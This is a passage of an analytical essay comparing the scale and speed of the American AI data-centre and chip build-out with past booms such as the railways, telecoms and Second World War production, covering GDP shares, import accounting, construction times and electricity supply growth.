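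The change makes the forecast more comparable with past booms, because investment statistics count money when companies spend it, whether or not the project is finished. It also makes the forecast depend more on plans for the distant future. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh assumes developers will never complete a further 226.9 GW, or 43% of the capacity in his model. Developers have dropped about a third of planned data centres in the past, so his assumption is cautious by comparison, though the current rush may have attracted weaker projects than usual. If developers dropped 60% and spending fell in proportion, the average would be about 2.5% of GDP, close to the figure for the railways.

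The forecast also requires spending to keep rising for years. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, puts hyperscaler capital expenditure at 1.4% of American GDP in 2025. The companies' plans for 2026 come to about 2.5%. If those figures are close to the totals for the whole build-out in those years, investment would have to average about 4.2% of GDP from 2027 to 2032 for the eight-year average to reach 3.63%.

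Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reported in August that analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend about 3% of US GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. Newer forecasts of $1.2 trillion for 2027 would be about 3.5%. To reach 3.63%, other developers and lenders would have to supply the difference, as they already do for Meta's campuses in Louisiana and Texas. That level is possible, but it is well above any figure in today's official statistics.

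### Measured spending so far

American national accounts have no separate category for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, describes three partial substitutes. Company accounts mix in other spending and leave out rented sites. Census figures for data centre construction cover the buildings but not the computers, which cost far more. Official figures for investment in computers include the servers but also ordinary office machines.

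Epoch AI tries to separate spending on AI from spending on office machines by estimating how much companies would have spent without AI. It takes computer investment as a share of GDP from 2015 to 2022, extends the trend to the present and attributes everything above the trend to AI. For example, if the trend predicted 0.5% of GDP and companies spent 1.1%, it would attribute 0.6% of GDP to AI. It then adds data centre construction from the Census figures and its own estimate of networking equipment.

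Epoch AI bases its networking estimate on the sales of Arista, a maker of network switches that a market research firm says has 19% of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches. That implies a world market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70% of this, about $25 billion, to the United States, then adds a type of Nvidia equipment. This part of the estimate involves the most guesswork but affects the total least, because $25 billion is less than 0.1% of GDP.

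Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Both figures probably include some ordinary business computing, because Epoch AI describes the change as a doubling of computing infrastructure's share of GDP, and a measure of AI alone should have been close to zero before the boom. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the 1.4%.

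Growth in computer investment since 2023 closely matches imports of GPUs and the growth of Nvidia's sales to American customers, which supports the method. But Soto and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind become less reliable over time, as things other than AI also change. Companies may be buying fewer ordinary computers to pay for AI, which would make the estimate too low. The trend years also include the rush to buy laptops for home working in 2020, which probably makes the trend too steep.

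Company accounts give a higher figure. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, calculates that the five hyperscalers spent about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 2% of American GDP, up from 1% a year earlier. Their latest quarterly reports add up to about $239 billion, or nearly 3%. But this measure divides worldwide spending by American GDP, and it includes Amazon's warehouses. Soto and colleagues put servers and networking at only about a third of the value of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025.

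Wider definitions of the build-out give larger numbers. The economics newsletter Apricitas adds all software investment to data centres and computers and gets more than $1 trillion a year, about 3.5% of GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues put all investment in information-processing equipment and software at about 4% of GDP. Most of the software in those totals would exist without AI.

| What the measure counts | Period | Share of American GDP | Source |
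| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres, computers and networking in the United States | January–March 2026 | 1.4% | Epoch AI |
| All hyperscaler capital expenditure, worldwide | January–March 2026 | about 2% | Klein |
| All hyperscaler capital expenditure, worldwide | latest quarter | about 2.9% | company reports |
| Data centres, computers and all software in the United States | around the start of 2026 | 3.5% | Apricitas |
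| Information-processing equipment and all software in the United States | 2025 | about 4% | Carpinelli and colleagues |

The first row is the most comparable to the past telecoms figures, because both cover investment inside the United States and include the industry's ordinary business. It is also the oldest of the relevant AI figures. The hyperscalers' quarterly spending has since grown by more than half, so the present share is almost certainly higher than 1.4%.

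Slok argues that the speed of the change matters as much as the level. He expects hyperscaler spending to rise from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. Telecoms investment rose 0.4 points in the late 1990s, and housing investment rose 2.2 points between the mid-1990s and 2005. Housing investment rose by at most half a point a year, while Slok expects hyperscaler spending to rise by 0.85 points a year between 2025 and 2027. Housing investment still reached a much higher level, 6.6% of GDP in 2005.

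His comparison is useful for judging the risk of a slump, because a rise or fall in investment adds to or subtracts from growth. It is less useful for ranking the build-out against history, because the 2027 figure is a forecast, some of the spending happens abroad, and the wartime build-up was far faster. American defence spending rose from about 2% of GDP in 1940 to 37.8% in 1944, or about nine points a year.

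### How imported chips enter GDP

A ranking can list AI investment as 3% of GDP even if that investment produces less than 3% of GDP, because GDP measures only what a country makes. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports, because the first three include goods made abroad.

When an American company buys a $100 server built entirely abroad, investment and imports each rise by $100, so GDP stays the same. If it pays American builders $100 to put up a hall for the server, GDP rises by $100. In the extreme case where all the computing equipment came from abroad, only about $13 billion of the $41 billion spent on a gigawatt would count towards American GDP.

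The real proportion is higher because Nvidia and other American companies earn a large part of a chip's price for designing it. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the statistics may miss some of that income if the companies do not fully record it as exports of services. Statisticians may also record some GPU servers as supplies that companies use up, which would leave them out of investment.

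Subtracting imports greatly reduces the contribution of investment in computers and software to recent growth. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that this investment added more than 1 percentage point to the annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2025, but almost 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Net of imports, it added 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and accounted for about a fifth of growth over the nine months. They cite similar work by the investment bank Evercore ISI, in which AI would have accounted for 70% of growth in the first half of the year if imports had not been subtracted.

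Several claims about AI's contribution to growth do not subtract imports, so they can be accurate about what Americans bought but overstate what they produced. S&P Global estimated that data centres and related technology supplied 80% of the growth in private domestic demand, a measure that excludes trade, in the first half of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025.

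Soto and colleagues subtract imports more carefully. Trade figures don't show whether an imported computer went to a data centre or a home, so the researchers count only part of computer imports as investment. That part equals the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If capital goods were $60 billion and consumer goods $40 billion, they would count 60% of computer imports. Their estimate of AI's contribution varies a lot from quarter to quarter, because a quarter with heavy purchases usually also has heavy imports. They call the method imperfect, and it also counts power projects unrelated to AI.

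AI also adds to GDP once a data centre opens and its owner starts selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues measured what the technology industries produced, instead of what companies invested, and found that these industries supplied about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025. That figure includes a good deal of business unrelated to AI.

None of the published rankings subtracts imports, for AI or for earlier booms. This is at least consistent, since American railways also bought many of their rails from Britain. Shares of GDP measure a boom's spending relative to national income, but they are a poorer guide to how much work it creates for domestic factories. On that measure, the AI build-out would fall further behind the war economy.

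### Which rankings hold

Relative to the size of the economy, no private boom comes close to the Second World War mobilisation by any method. Railway spending was larger than telecoms spending on average and at its peak, and larger than Interstate spending on average, at its peak and in total. Housing investment, which none of the infrastructure rankings includes, peaked in 2005 at a higher share of the economy than the railways did, and at more than twice the hyperscalers' present share.

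The build-out has also passed the telecoms boom as a yearly share of GDP. Epoch AI's figure for early 2026 is 1.4%, compared with a telecoms peak of 1.2%, and the share has risen by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for telecoms. The build-out's total is probably still smaller. Van Nieuwerburgh's two averages for telecoms imply a total of between 6% and 9% of one year's GDP. Large technology companies' capital expenditure from 2023 to 2026, at roughly 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.4% and 2.5% of GDP, comes to a little over 5%. On present plans it should pass the telecoms total in 2027 or 2028.

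The AI build-out is already several times larger per year than construction of the Interstates alone, but only about level with all road building in the 1950s and 1960s. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, places it among the largest technology-driven investment booms in American history, which is a safer claim than ranking it first.

Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), the page for Van Nieuwerburgh's interview, bases its claim that AI will be larger than the railways on a forecast of average yearly spending. Actual AI spending has not reached the railways' peak by any measure. The total would also be far smaller, since eight years at 3.63% of GDP would come to 29% of one year's GDP, against Moorhouse's figure of 207% for the railways.

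Historians could settle part of the comparison by recalculating past booms on one basis, counting trains as railway investment and comparing the railways' best eight years with AI's. The national accounts would also need a separate line for data centre equipment, and the hyperscalers would need to report how much they spend in the United States and how much of it is for AI. Even then, the ranking against the railways would depend on spending that has not happened yet. If AI investment inside the United States, counted on the same basis as the railways' with trains included, stays below 3% of GDP through 2028, Van Nieuwerburgh's average will be very hard to reach, because the final four years would need to average more than 4.5%.

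## How fast factories were built in the war, and how fast data centres and chip plants are built now

American defence spending rose very quickly after 1940, but factory output took longer to rise. Aircraft makers needed more than two years to reach the output Roosevelt had asked for, and some of the most famous plants made almost nothing in their first year. Wartime builders were fastest at jobs they did many times over, such as welding hundreds of identical cargo ships. The companies behind the AI build-out have had much less chance to repeat the same job, because the chips they are building for change so quickly.

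### Aircraft and the slow start of Willow Run

The table gives the number of military aircraft the services accepted from factories each year, including some from Canada that the United States paid for. The figures come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a chapter of Army Air Forces statistics.

| Year | All military aircraft | Heavy and very heavy bombers | Trainers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 | 2,731 |
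| 1941 | 19,445 | 319 | 9,376 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,618 | 17,632 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,616 | 19,942 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 16,334 | 7,578 |

Roosevelt's 1940 goal of 50,000 aircraft a year was about 4,170 a month. Monthly deliveries first passed that rate in August 1942, 27 months after he set the goal, and peaked at 9,086 in March 1944. After Pearl Harbor he raised the goal to 60,000 for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943. Factories fell short by a fifth in 1942 and by almost a third in 1943.

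By the time of Pearl Harbor, factories had finished only one in twelve of the war's aircraft, and few of the largest planes, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). Field is an economic historian who doubts much of the usual story about wartime production.

Counting aircraft understates the growth in output, because almost half of the aircraft delivered in 1941 were trainers, while many delivered in 1944 were four-engined bombers. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, also measures output by weight. The industry produced 24.6 million pounds of aircraft in 1940 and 1,101 million in 1944, about 45 times as much. On average, output doubled roughly every nine months.

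New plants contributed little to the early part of this growth. Three of the B-24 bomber plants show the difference between enlarging a working factory and starting a new one.

| B-24s accepted | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consolidated, San Diego (existing plant, enlarged) | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth (new plant) | 0 | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 |
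| Ford, Willow Run (new plant) | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 |

Ford started building Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and planned a full car-style assembly line from the start. According to *The Production Record*, Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers, had trouble adapting car methods to aircraft and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. It also had to redraw the whole B-24 bomber, because the existing drawings left out details that skilled aircraft workers knew from memory. In 1942 the San Diego plant delivered 47 times as many B-24s as Willow Run.

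The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart* gives Willow Run's production rate in April 1944 as one bomber every 63 minutes. That must be the line's best rate during working hours, since the year's deliveries average one every 2.2 hours around the clock. The museum's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* gives a total of 8,685 B-24s, more than the 6,792 that the Air Forces accepted there, probably because the museum's total includes kits that Ford sent to other companies for assembly.

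Willow Run took about three years to go from farmland to full output. In 1942, the American military got its bombers mainly from companies that already made them.

### Liberty ships and synthetic rubber

Sixteen American yards built the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, to one standard design. They delivered 2,580 of them in about four years, the largest production run of any ship. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected the records of the four largest yards.

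| Yard | First ship | Last ship | Fastest ship | Labour on first ship | Labour on last ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 days | 48 days | 31 days | 1.74 million hours | 475,000 hours |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 159 days | 27 days | 7 days | 1.16 million hours | 352,000 hours |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 244 days | 40 days | 28 days | 1.20 million hours | 465,000 hours |
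| Oregon | 253 days | 25 days | 20 days | 1.06 million hours | 530,000 hours |

The seven-day ship was a publicity stunt, and Richmond's next fastest took 25 days.

A yard could build only as many ships at once as it had ways, the berths where workers assemble a hull before launching it. Shipbuilders traditionally did nearly all the work there. The Liberty yards instead welded together large sections on open ground inland, moved them by rail or crane, and lifted them onto the hull. Each ship spent less time on the ways, and workers usually laid the next keel within a day of a launch.

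Work on the Calship yard began on 10 January 1941. Workers laid the first keel that May, while much of the yard was unfinished, and delivered the ship in late February 1942, more than thirteen months after work on the yard began. Admiral Vickery, who oversaw the programme, told Congress that a new yard took about a year to get "really producing".

Synthetic rubber took longer, because the country had to create an industry almost from nothing. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97% of the American supply of natural rubber. A plan for synthetic plants had existed since November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who ran the government's main lending agency, cancelled it in February 1941 to save money (Field, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, 2026). The main ingredient was butadiene, a gas made from petroleum or alcohol. The first butadiene plant opened in April 1943, but the three largest petroleum-based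 ones did not start until 1944 and then ran below their planned capacity (Conversable Economist, *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good*, 2026).

Output of the main type of synthetic rubber was 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, by the Polymer Science Learning Center's figures. This rapid rise came about two years after the loss of Southeast Asia, and even then manufacturers had to blend synthetic with natural rubber for most products. The country nearly ran out of natural rubber in 1944. Field calculates that buying and storing enough natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million, while building and running the 51 synthetic plants cost more than $2 billion.

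### The 1942 dispute over what the economy could make

In early 1942 the Army, the Navy, the merchant shipping programme and the Allies were all increasing their orders, which together exceeded what the United States could produce. In February the War Production Board set up a Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan. Its head of research was Simon Kuznets, who had done much to develop American national income statistics.

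The committee started from the size of the whole economy. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) gives the figures from the committee's first meeting, on 20 February 1942. The staff expected national income of $105–110 billion that year, and after looking at materials and labour they concluded that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction. Pay and food for the troops would take another $7 billion, bringing the war's share to more than two-fifths of the economy. For 1943 they thought $60 billion of munitions and construction was possible.

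In December, planned production for 1942 was $35 billion, which was within the limit. By February, new orders for ships, Allied supplies and factories had raised it to $47 billion, about a sixth over the limit. The president's longer-range goal was further out of reach. His programme called for spending $140–150 billion by September 1943, but the committee's estimates allowed about $85 billion of munitions and construction between the start of 1942 and that date, or roughly $100 billion with pay and food. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, still decided to aim for $47 billion in 1942.

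Military leaders resisted these calculations. *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a book review from the Hoover Institution, describes how Nathan, Kuznets and their colleague Stacy May argued with General Brehon Somervell, the Army's head of supply, and with senior Navy and War Department officials about whether the country could equip an invasion of Europe in 1943.

According to HistoryNet, the procurement agencies signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could produce, and manufacturers exaggerated their needs to get a larger share of the metal. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, reports that scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, stopped for short periods in the summer and autumn of 1942 because materials had not arrived. With materials this short, an extra order could reduce total output by leaving another factory with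 half-finished tanks.

The economists largely won. That autumn the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the programme for 1943, and the board began giving each agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its contractors. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes the dispute as leading to one of the key decisions that shaped how many people served in uniform.

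Nobody with the authority to act on this calculation does it for the AI build-out. Instead, buyers who can't or won't pay higher prices go without. Higher prices also discourage some exaggerated orders, because a company has to pay for what it reserves. But buyers can still ask for more than they need, much as manufacturers did in 1942, and suppliers can't easily tell which orders reflect real need.

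### Where the speed came from

The growth in aircraft output seems to have come more from extra workers than from new production techniques, although *The Production Record* credits the techniques above everything else. According to estimates in the same chapter, employment on aircraft rose perhaps sixteenfold and floor space perhaps twelvefold, while output by weight rose 45-fold, so each worker produced a little under three times as much. The techniques still mattered, because assembly lines let companies use new workers whom they could never have trained as all-round aircraft mechanics.

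Factories also postponed some of the difficult work. The services kept asking for more armour, fuel or guns, and each change stopped the production line. So from early 1942 the factories built standard models, and separate modification centres adapted them for each theatre of war. The centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Factory labour hours per aircraft fell quickly (from 35,400 in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later for Boeing's B-17), but these figures exclude work at the modification centres.

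Part of the improvement came from the pressure itself. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, used monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants on the hours of work that went into the last plane delivered each month. Simply comparing orders with productivity would mislead, because the military gave more orders to plants it expected to do well. Ilzetzki instead predicted demand at each plant from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. If the war required more bombers, every bomber plant got more orders, including those that were no better than before.

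He found that each extra 1% of demand raised a typical plant's productivity by about a third of 1%. If orders rose by 30%, the plant would get about 10% more from the same workers and machines. The gain in the following year was 60–100% larger in plants that were already running close to their limits. These plants moved from hand-building to production lines and sent about 10% of their work hours to other factories within six months. They also did better at limiting absenteeism and turnover.

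Ilzetzki's estimate would be too high if a better way of building bombers spread through all the bomber plants at the same time, because that would raise both national output and each plant's productivity. But the result explains how output could keep rising after late 1941, when the economy was already close to full employment.

Today's chip suppliers are under pressure similar to that on wartime aircraft makers, which gives some reason to expect more from them than their present capacity suggests. The gains would probably be smaller, though, because aircraft makers in 1940 had yet to adopt most methods of mass production, while an advanced chip plant already runs day and night with very little handwork.

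### How much of the speed was real

Economists long treated the Liberty ship as the best example of learning by doing, the idea that people get faster at a job simply by repeating it. In earlier studies, they found that output rose 11–34% with each doubling of the number of ships a yard had built. They assumed that the yards' equipment, ships and methods stayed much the same.

Thompson found from Calship's records that the shipyard's equipment and assembly space had grown over time. The first approvals for the yard, in January and April 1941, covered only about a third of what the government eventually invested there. Later approvals paid for bigger cranes, more welding equipment and larger areas for assembling sections. When he replaced the number of ships already built with cumulative investment in the standard calculation, it predicted output about equally well. Investment and the number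 of ships built had risen together, so earlier researchers had credited experience with gains that may have come from the added equipment and space.

Thompson had two further reasons to favour the cranes as an explanation for the growth in productivity. First, the big investments followed new contracts, such as those after Pearl Harbor and after the heavy losses to submarines in early 1942, so managers had not simply learned from experience what they needed. Second, crews built the early ships by slower methods in a yard that lacked much of its equipment. Thompson thinks this start-up period could explain about half of the growth.

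The ships also got worse. In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady* split in two at its dock in calm water, a day after completion. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures serious enough to endanger or destroy them, and another 291 had less dangerous ones. The causes included poor welding, which bonuses for fast work had encouraged. In some yards welders filled joints with loose metal and welded over the top. The main inspection agency had told yards in early 1942 that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more than making them fully durable.

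Thompson estimates that as direct labour per ship at the Calship yard fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, the chance of a fracture rose from about zero to almost one in three. Design changes in the spring of 1943 cut it to about one in ten. When he converted the cost of repairs and lost service into hours of work, lower quality accounted for only a small part of the rise in productivity, while capital accounted for most of it.

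In the 1997 paper he concluded that almost nothing was left for learning to explain, though he relied on what he called "creative guesswork" to estimate usable equipment from approvals. Thompson (2001), the version published in a leading journal, is more cautious, concluding that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital figures and that some of the gains came at the expense of quality. That seems the safer reading, since his best data cover one yard.

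If Thompson is even partly right, a company today may be able to build faster by buying cranes and putting up large assembly sheds before the work starts, instead of relying only on experience, which it can't buy.

Field doubts the wartime record as a whole. *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) finds that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, the amount produced from a given quantity of labour and capital together, fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. Between 1941 and 1945 it fell by 5.1% a year, or almost a fifth in total.

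Overall productivity can fall even though every product gets cheaper to make. Suppose a factory makes B-24s in steadily fewer hours, then stops to install new tools and starts on the larger B-29 at a much higher cost, which then falls. At any moment, somebody watching the line would see productivity rising, but the factory might still get less from its workers and machines at the end than at the beginning. Shortages reduced productivity further, as companies hoarded materials and lines stood idle.

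The weakness of Field's argument is that nobody knows how much a B-29 was worth compared with a B-24. The B-29 cost about three times as much, but it flew further, carried more and had a pressurised cabin. If it was worth three B-24s, productivity in bomber manufacturing was much better than Field's figures imply. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument. Field puts more trust in his comparison of 1941 with 1948, which depends less on the value of bombers because he counts both as peacetime years.

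Field and Ilzetzki mostly measure different things. Ilzetzki measures hours per plane on lines that were making the same model, while Field covers all of manufacturing, including changeovers, idle weeks and new plants. The country got its aircraft quickly by using far more labour and capital than a peacetime company would have accepted. The government paid for that waste, whereas a hyperscaler has to justify similar waste to its shareholders.

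### How long data centres take now

In 2024 xAI, now SpaceXAI, built its Colossus cluster in Memphis in just over four months. According to Berg and Ho, people in the industry would normally consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. But xAI put the chips in an empty appliance factory, so the walls and roof were already there.

The largest sites have taken longer. SpaceXAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and had almost a gigawatt there by November 2026, about 20 months later. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, was farmland until 2024 and had passed a gigawatt by November 2026, so building that much capacity on empty land took two years or a little more.

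These times depend on what counts as finished. A data centre campus has many separate halls, and its owner can switch on the first while builders are still pouring concrete for the last, much as Calship laid keels in an unfinished yard. The time to the first working hall is therefore a poor guide to the time for a whole campus, just as Willow Run's first bomber was a poor guide to its production rate in 1944.

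Getting a site ready for the chips also takes an electricity supply, which can hold up a finished building.

### The delay at Abilene

Stargate is a data centre programme that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025, with a goal of spending $500 billion in four years. The developer Crusoe is building its flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle, with OpenAI as the user. Work there began in mid-2024, and the campus was due to reach its full capacity of 1.2 GW by March 2026.

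In July 2026 the magazine Palladium reported that the campus might not have full power until mid-2027. Some parts of the site had working substations, while others were empty. If that date holds, the campus will have taken about three years instead of 21 months, though OpenAI already uses part of it for computing.

OpenAI and Oracle also dropped a plan to add almost another gigawatt next to it. The paperwork and financing were ready, but negotiations had stalled through the first half of 2026 and OpenAI's forecasts had changed, so it no longer wanted the extra capacity. Palladium blames the way the deal divided the risk, because the lenders relied on a single tenant, the contract had no agreed fee for backing out, and no second customer was waiting to take over the space.

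Palladium explains the cancelled expansion better than it explains the late campus, and only the late campus provides much evidence of how fast people can build. Its delay shows that an announced date can be off by more than a year even when the project has a president's public support and billions of dollars in loans. The delay does not prove that two years is unrealistic for a site of this size, because New Carlisle passed a gigawatt while Abilene was still unfinished.

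The cancellation has no close parallel in the war's aircraft programme. Ford was late at Willow Run, but the Air Forces still wanted the bombers, so Ford had the time and money to fix the plant. Abilene's builders depended on one young company's forecast of its own demand.

### Chip plants, memory and packaging

Chip plants take longer to build than data centres, and longer in America than in Taiwan. TSMC broke ground on its Fab 18 in southern Taiwan in January 2018 and was making chips in volume by the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. It began building its first advanced plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, about three and a half years later. The comparison is fair because the two plants started with closely related generations of chip.

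TSMC first aimed to start production in Arizona in 2024. In 2023 it moved the date to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the specialised equipment, but it finished slightly ahead of the new schedule. Some of the extra time probably comes from building in a new country for the first time, and later plants on the same site should avoid part of it.

Even in Taiwan, building a chip plant takes at least as long as the wartime rubber programme did. A United States cut off from Asian chips would have to expect to wait several years for new plants, plus the time needed to build up the suppliers around them. Stockpiling, Field's answer for rubber, would help less with chips, because a stored AI chip loses much of its value as better ones appear, while natural rubber keeps for three to five years in a warehouse.

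So far AI companies have avoided part of the wait for new plants by taking over existing capacity. In 2025 they used only a small part of the world's advanced chip production, so they could displace chips for phones and other products. But they already took almost all the specialised memory and packaging, so growth there has to come from new production lines or from converting lines that now make ordinary memory and simpler packages.

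Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, the same pace as American aircraft output by weight from 1940 to 1944. The two rates match partly because of how output is measured. A new chip design can deliver more computing from the same factory, whereas a heavier bomber needs more aluminium and usually more work. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, as Berg and Ho assumed, then spending must rise a little less than twofold each year for computing to rise 2.5-fold. The physical expansion of the chip industry has therefore been slower than that of the wartime aircraft industry, though still very fast for a business of its size.

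### Comparing like with like

Most claims that America has lost or recovered the ability to build quickly compare different kinds of job. Colossus took four months in an existing building, so comparing it with the three years at Willow Run makes little sense. The table groups the examples by kind of job.

| Kind of job | In the war | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using an existing plant or building | San Diego went from 169 B-24s in 1941 to 1,123 in 1942 | Colossus: just over 4 months. Colossus 2: about 20 months to almost 1 GW |
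| Starting on empty land | Calship: 13 months to the first ship. Willow Run: about 3 years to full output | New Carlisle: about 2 years to 1 GW. Abilene: about 3 years to 1.2 GW if finished in mid-2027. TSMC in Arizona: about 3.5 years to volume production |
| Repeating a design | Calship: from 273 days for the first ship to 48 for the last | Few published figures |

Converting a factory to war production was harder than converting one to a data centre is now. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, its existing tools could supply only about a tenth of what it needed. A data centre company buys its servers, so once the power and cooling work, most of the remaining job is installing them.

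A gigawatt data centre campus on empty land takes two or three years to build, close to the time Ford needed at Willow Run. Chip plants take longer, but they are also far more complicated than anything the Defense Plant Corporation paid for.

The war's most impressive gains came from repetition, where the AI build-out has the least to show. Liberty yards built one design for years, while chip designers replace their products every year or two. Palladium points out that substations and cooling systems sized for one generation of chips lose value when the next arrives. Each change resembles the switch from the B-24 to the B-29, when much of what workers had learned stopped being useful. Aircraft makers responded by freezing the design built in the factory and modifying the planes afterwards. The equivalent for AI would be a standard building with enough spare power and cooling for several generations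 of chips, which would cost more at first.

### What would show that construction can go faster

If a company built the same campus twice on empty land, and the first gigawatt took two years and the second about one, that would be the best evidence that data centres could gain from repetition as the shipyards did. Another fast conversion of an existing building would be much weaker evidence, because the supply of large empty buildings with good power connections is limited.

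For chip plants, the test is whether TSMC can build its later Arizona plants in close to the roughly 27 months it needed in Taiwan. If they still take more than three years, inexperience was not the only cause of the first plant's problems. Chip sales are a weaker test, because better designs can keep sales high while construction slows.

Companies could settle much of the question by publishing the labour hours and construction days for each building, as the Maritime Commission recorded them for each ship. Without such records, outsiders have mostly satellite images and press releases, and can't tell whether a campus went up faster because its builders had improved or because they had hired twice as many people. The records would also need to cover breakdowns, since the ships Calship built with the least labour were the most likely to crack.

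## How fast electricity supply can grow

A data centre can't open until it has enough electricity, and power companies usually take longer to supply it than builders take to put up the building. People who think power supply could grow much faster often cite the two decades after 1950, when American electricity use rose about 8% a year. The AI build-out would need growth at about half that rate, but because the grid is now much larger, utilities would have to install far more new equipment each year than they ever did then.

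### The postwar rate on today's grid

EIA's *Table 8.9 Electricity End Use, 1949-2011* lists US electricity use as 291 terawatt-hours in 1950 and 1,392 in 1970, an average growth rate of 8.1% a year. The country used about 4,195 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the same rate would add about 340 in a year, which would take about 39 GW of generation running continuously.

Using generation instead of consumption, which is lower because power lines lose some electricity, barely changes the answer. Generation rose from 334 to 1,535 terawatt-hours over the same 20 years, or 7.9% a year, according to EIA's *Table 8.1 Electricity Overview, Selected Years, 1949-2011*. The same rate applied to 2025's generation of 4,425 terawatt-hours would add 350 in a year. The country has never grown its supply by that much. Between 1949 and 2011, the largest annual rise in retail sales was 157 terawatt-hours, in 2010,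 when the economy was recovering from a recession.

Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that developers will complete 183 GW of data centres by 2032. The table adds these data centres' electricity use to the 4,309 terawatt-hours the country generated in 2024 and spreads the increase over eight years. It excludes line losses and growth in other electricity use.

| Average load | Use in 2032 | Average added each year | Growth needed for AI alone |
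| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1,600 terawatt-hours | 200 | 4.0% a year |
| 80% | 1,280 terawatt-hours | 160 | 3.3% a year |
| 60% | 960 terawatt-hours | 120 | 2.6% a year |

American data centres most likely run at 70–90% of their capacity on average. They used 312.6 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the America First Policy Institute. If their capacity was 50 GW, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, they ran at about 71%. The research firm BloombergNEF put their demand at 40 GW (De Chant 2025, *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035*), which would raise the figure to 89%.

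Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW is also well above what most other forecasters expect. *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) reports that BloombergNEF expects 106 GW by 2035, an increase of 66 GW, even after raising its forecast by 36%. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, expects data centres to use 9–17% of American generation by 2030. Under Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast, the new campuses alone would use about 23% by 2032 at an 80% load.

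Forecasts of data centre energy use have missed badly. According to the National Academies, Congress asked for a study in the early 2000s partly because of fears that data centres could use a third of American energy by 2030. Some of the early growth in their energy use came from idle servers and poor cooling, which owners could fix.

Actual growth is much slower than the table requires. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, forecasts that total generation will rise by 114 terawatt-hours in 2026, partly because of a hot summer, and by 56 in 2027. The 2026 increase exceeds the 1960s average of 78 but is only a third of the 340 required. Commercial customers account for 63% of the growth in electricity sales in 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is about 50 terawatt-hours for all the country's offices, shops and data centres combined, while Van Nieuwerburgh's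 forecast requires about 160 for AI alone. Sales exclude power that data centres generate for themselves, but on-site plants are unlikely to fill a gap that large yet.

### Why a lower rate can be harder

US developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and as of February planned to add 86 GW in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The last column, from Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026), shows what had opened by June.

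| Type | Added in 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Opened January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 27.2 GW | 43.4 GW | 11.5 GW |
| Batteries | 15 GW | 24 GW | 8.2 GW |
| Wind | under 6 GW | 11.8 GW | – |
| Gas | – | 6.3 GW | 2.7 GW (all fossil fuels) |

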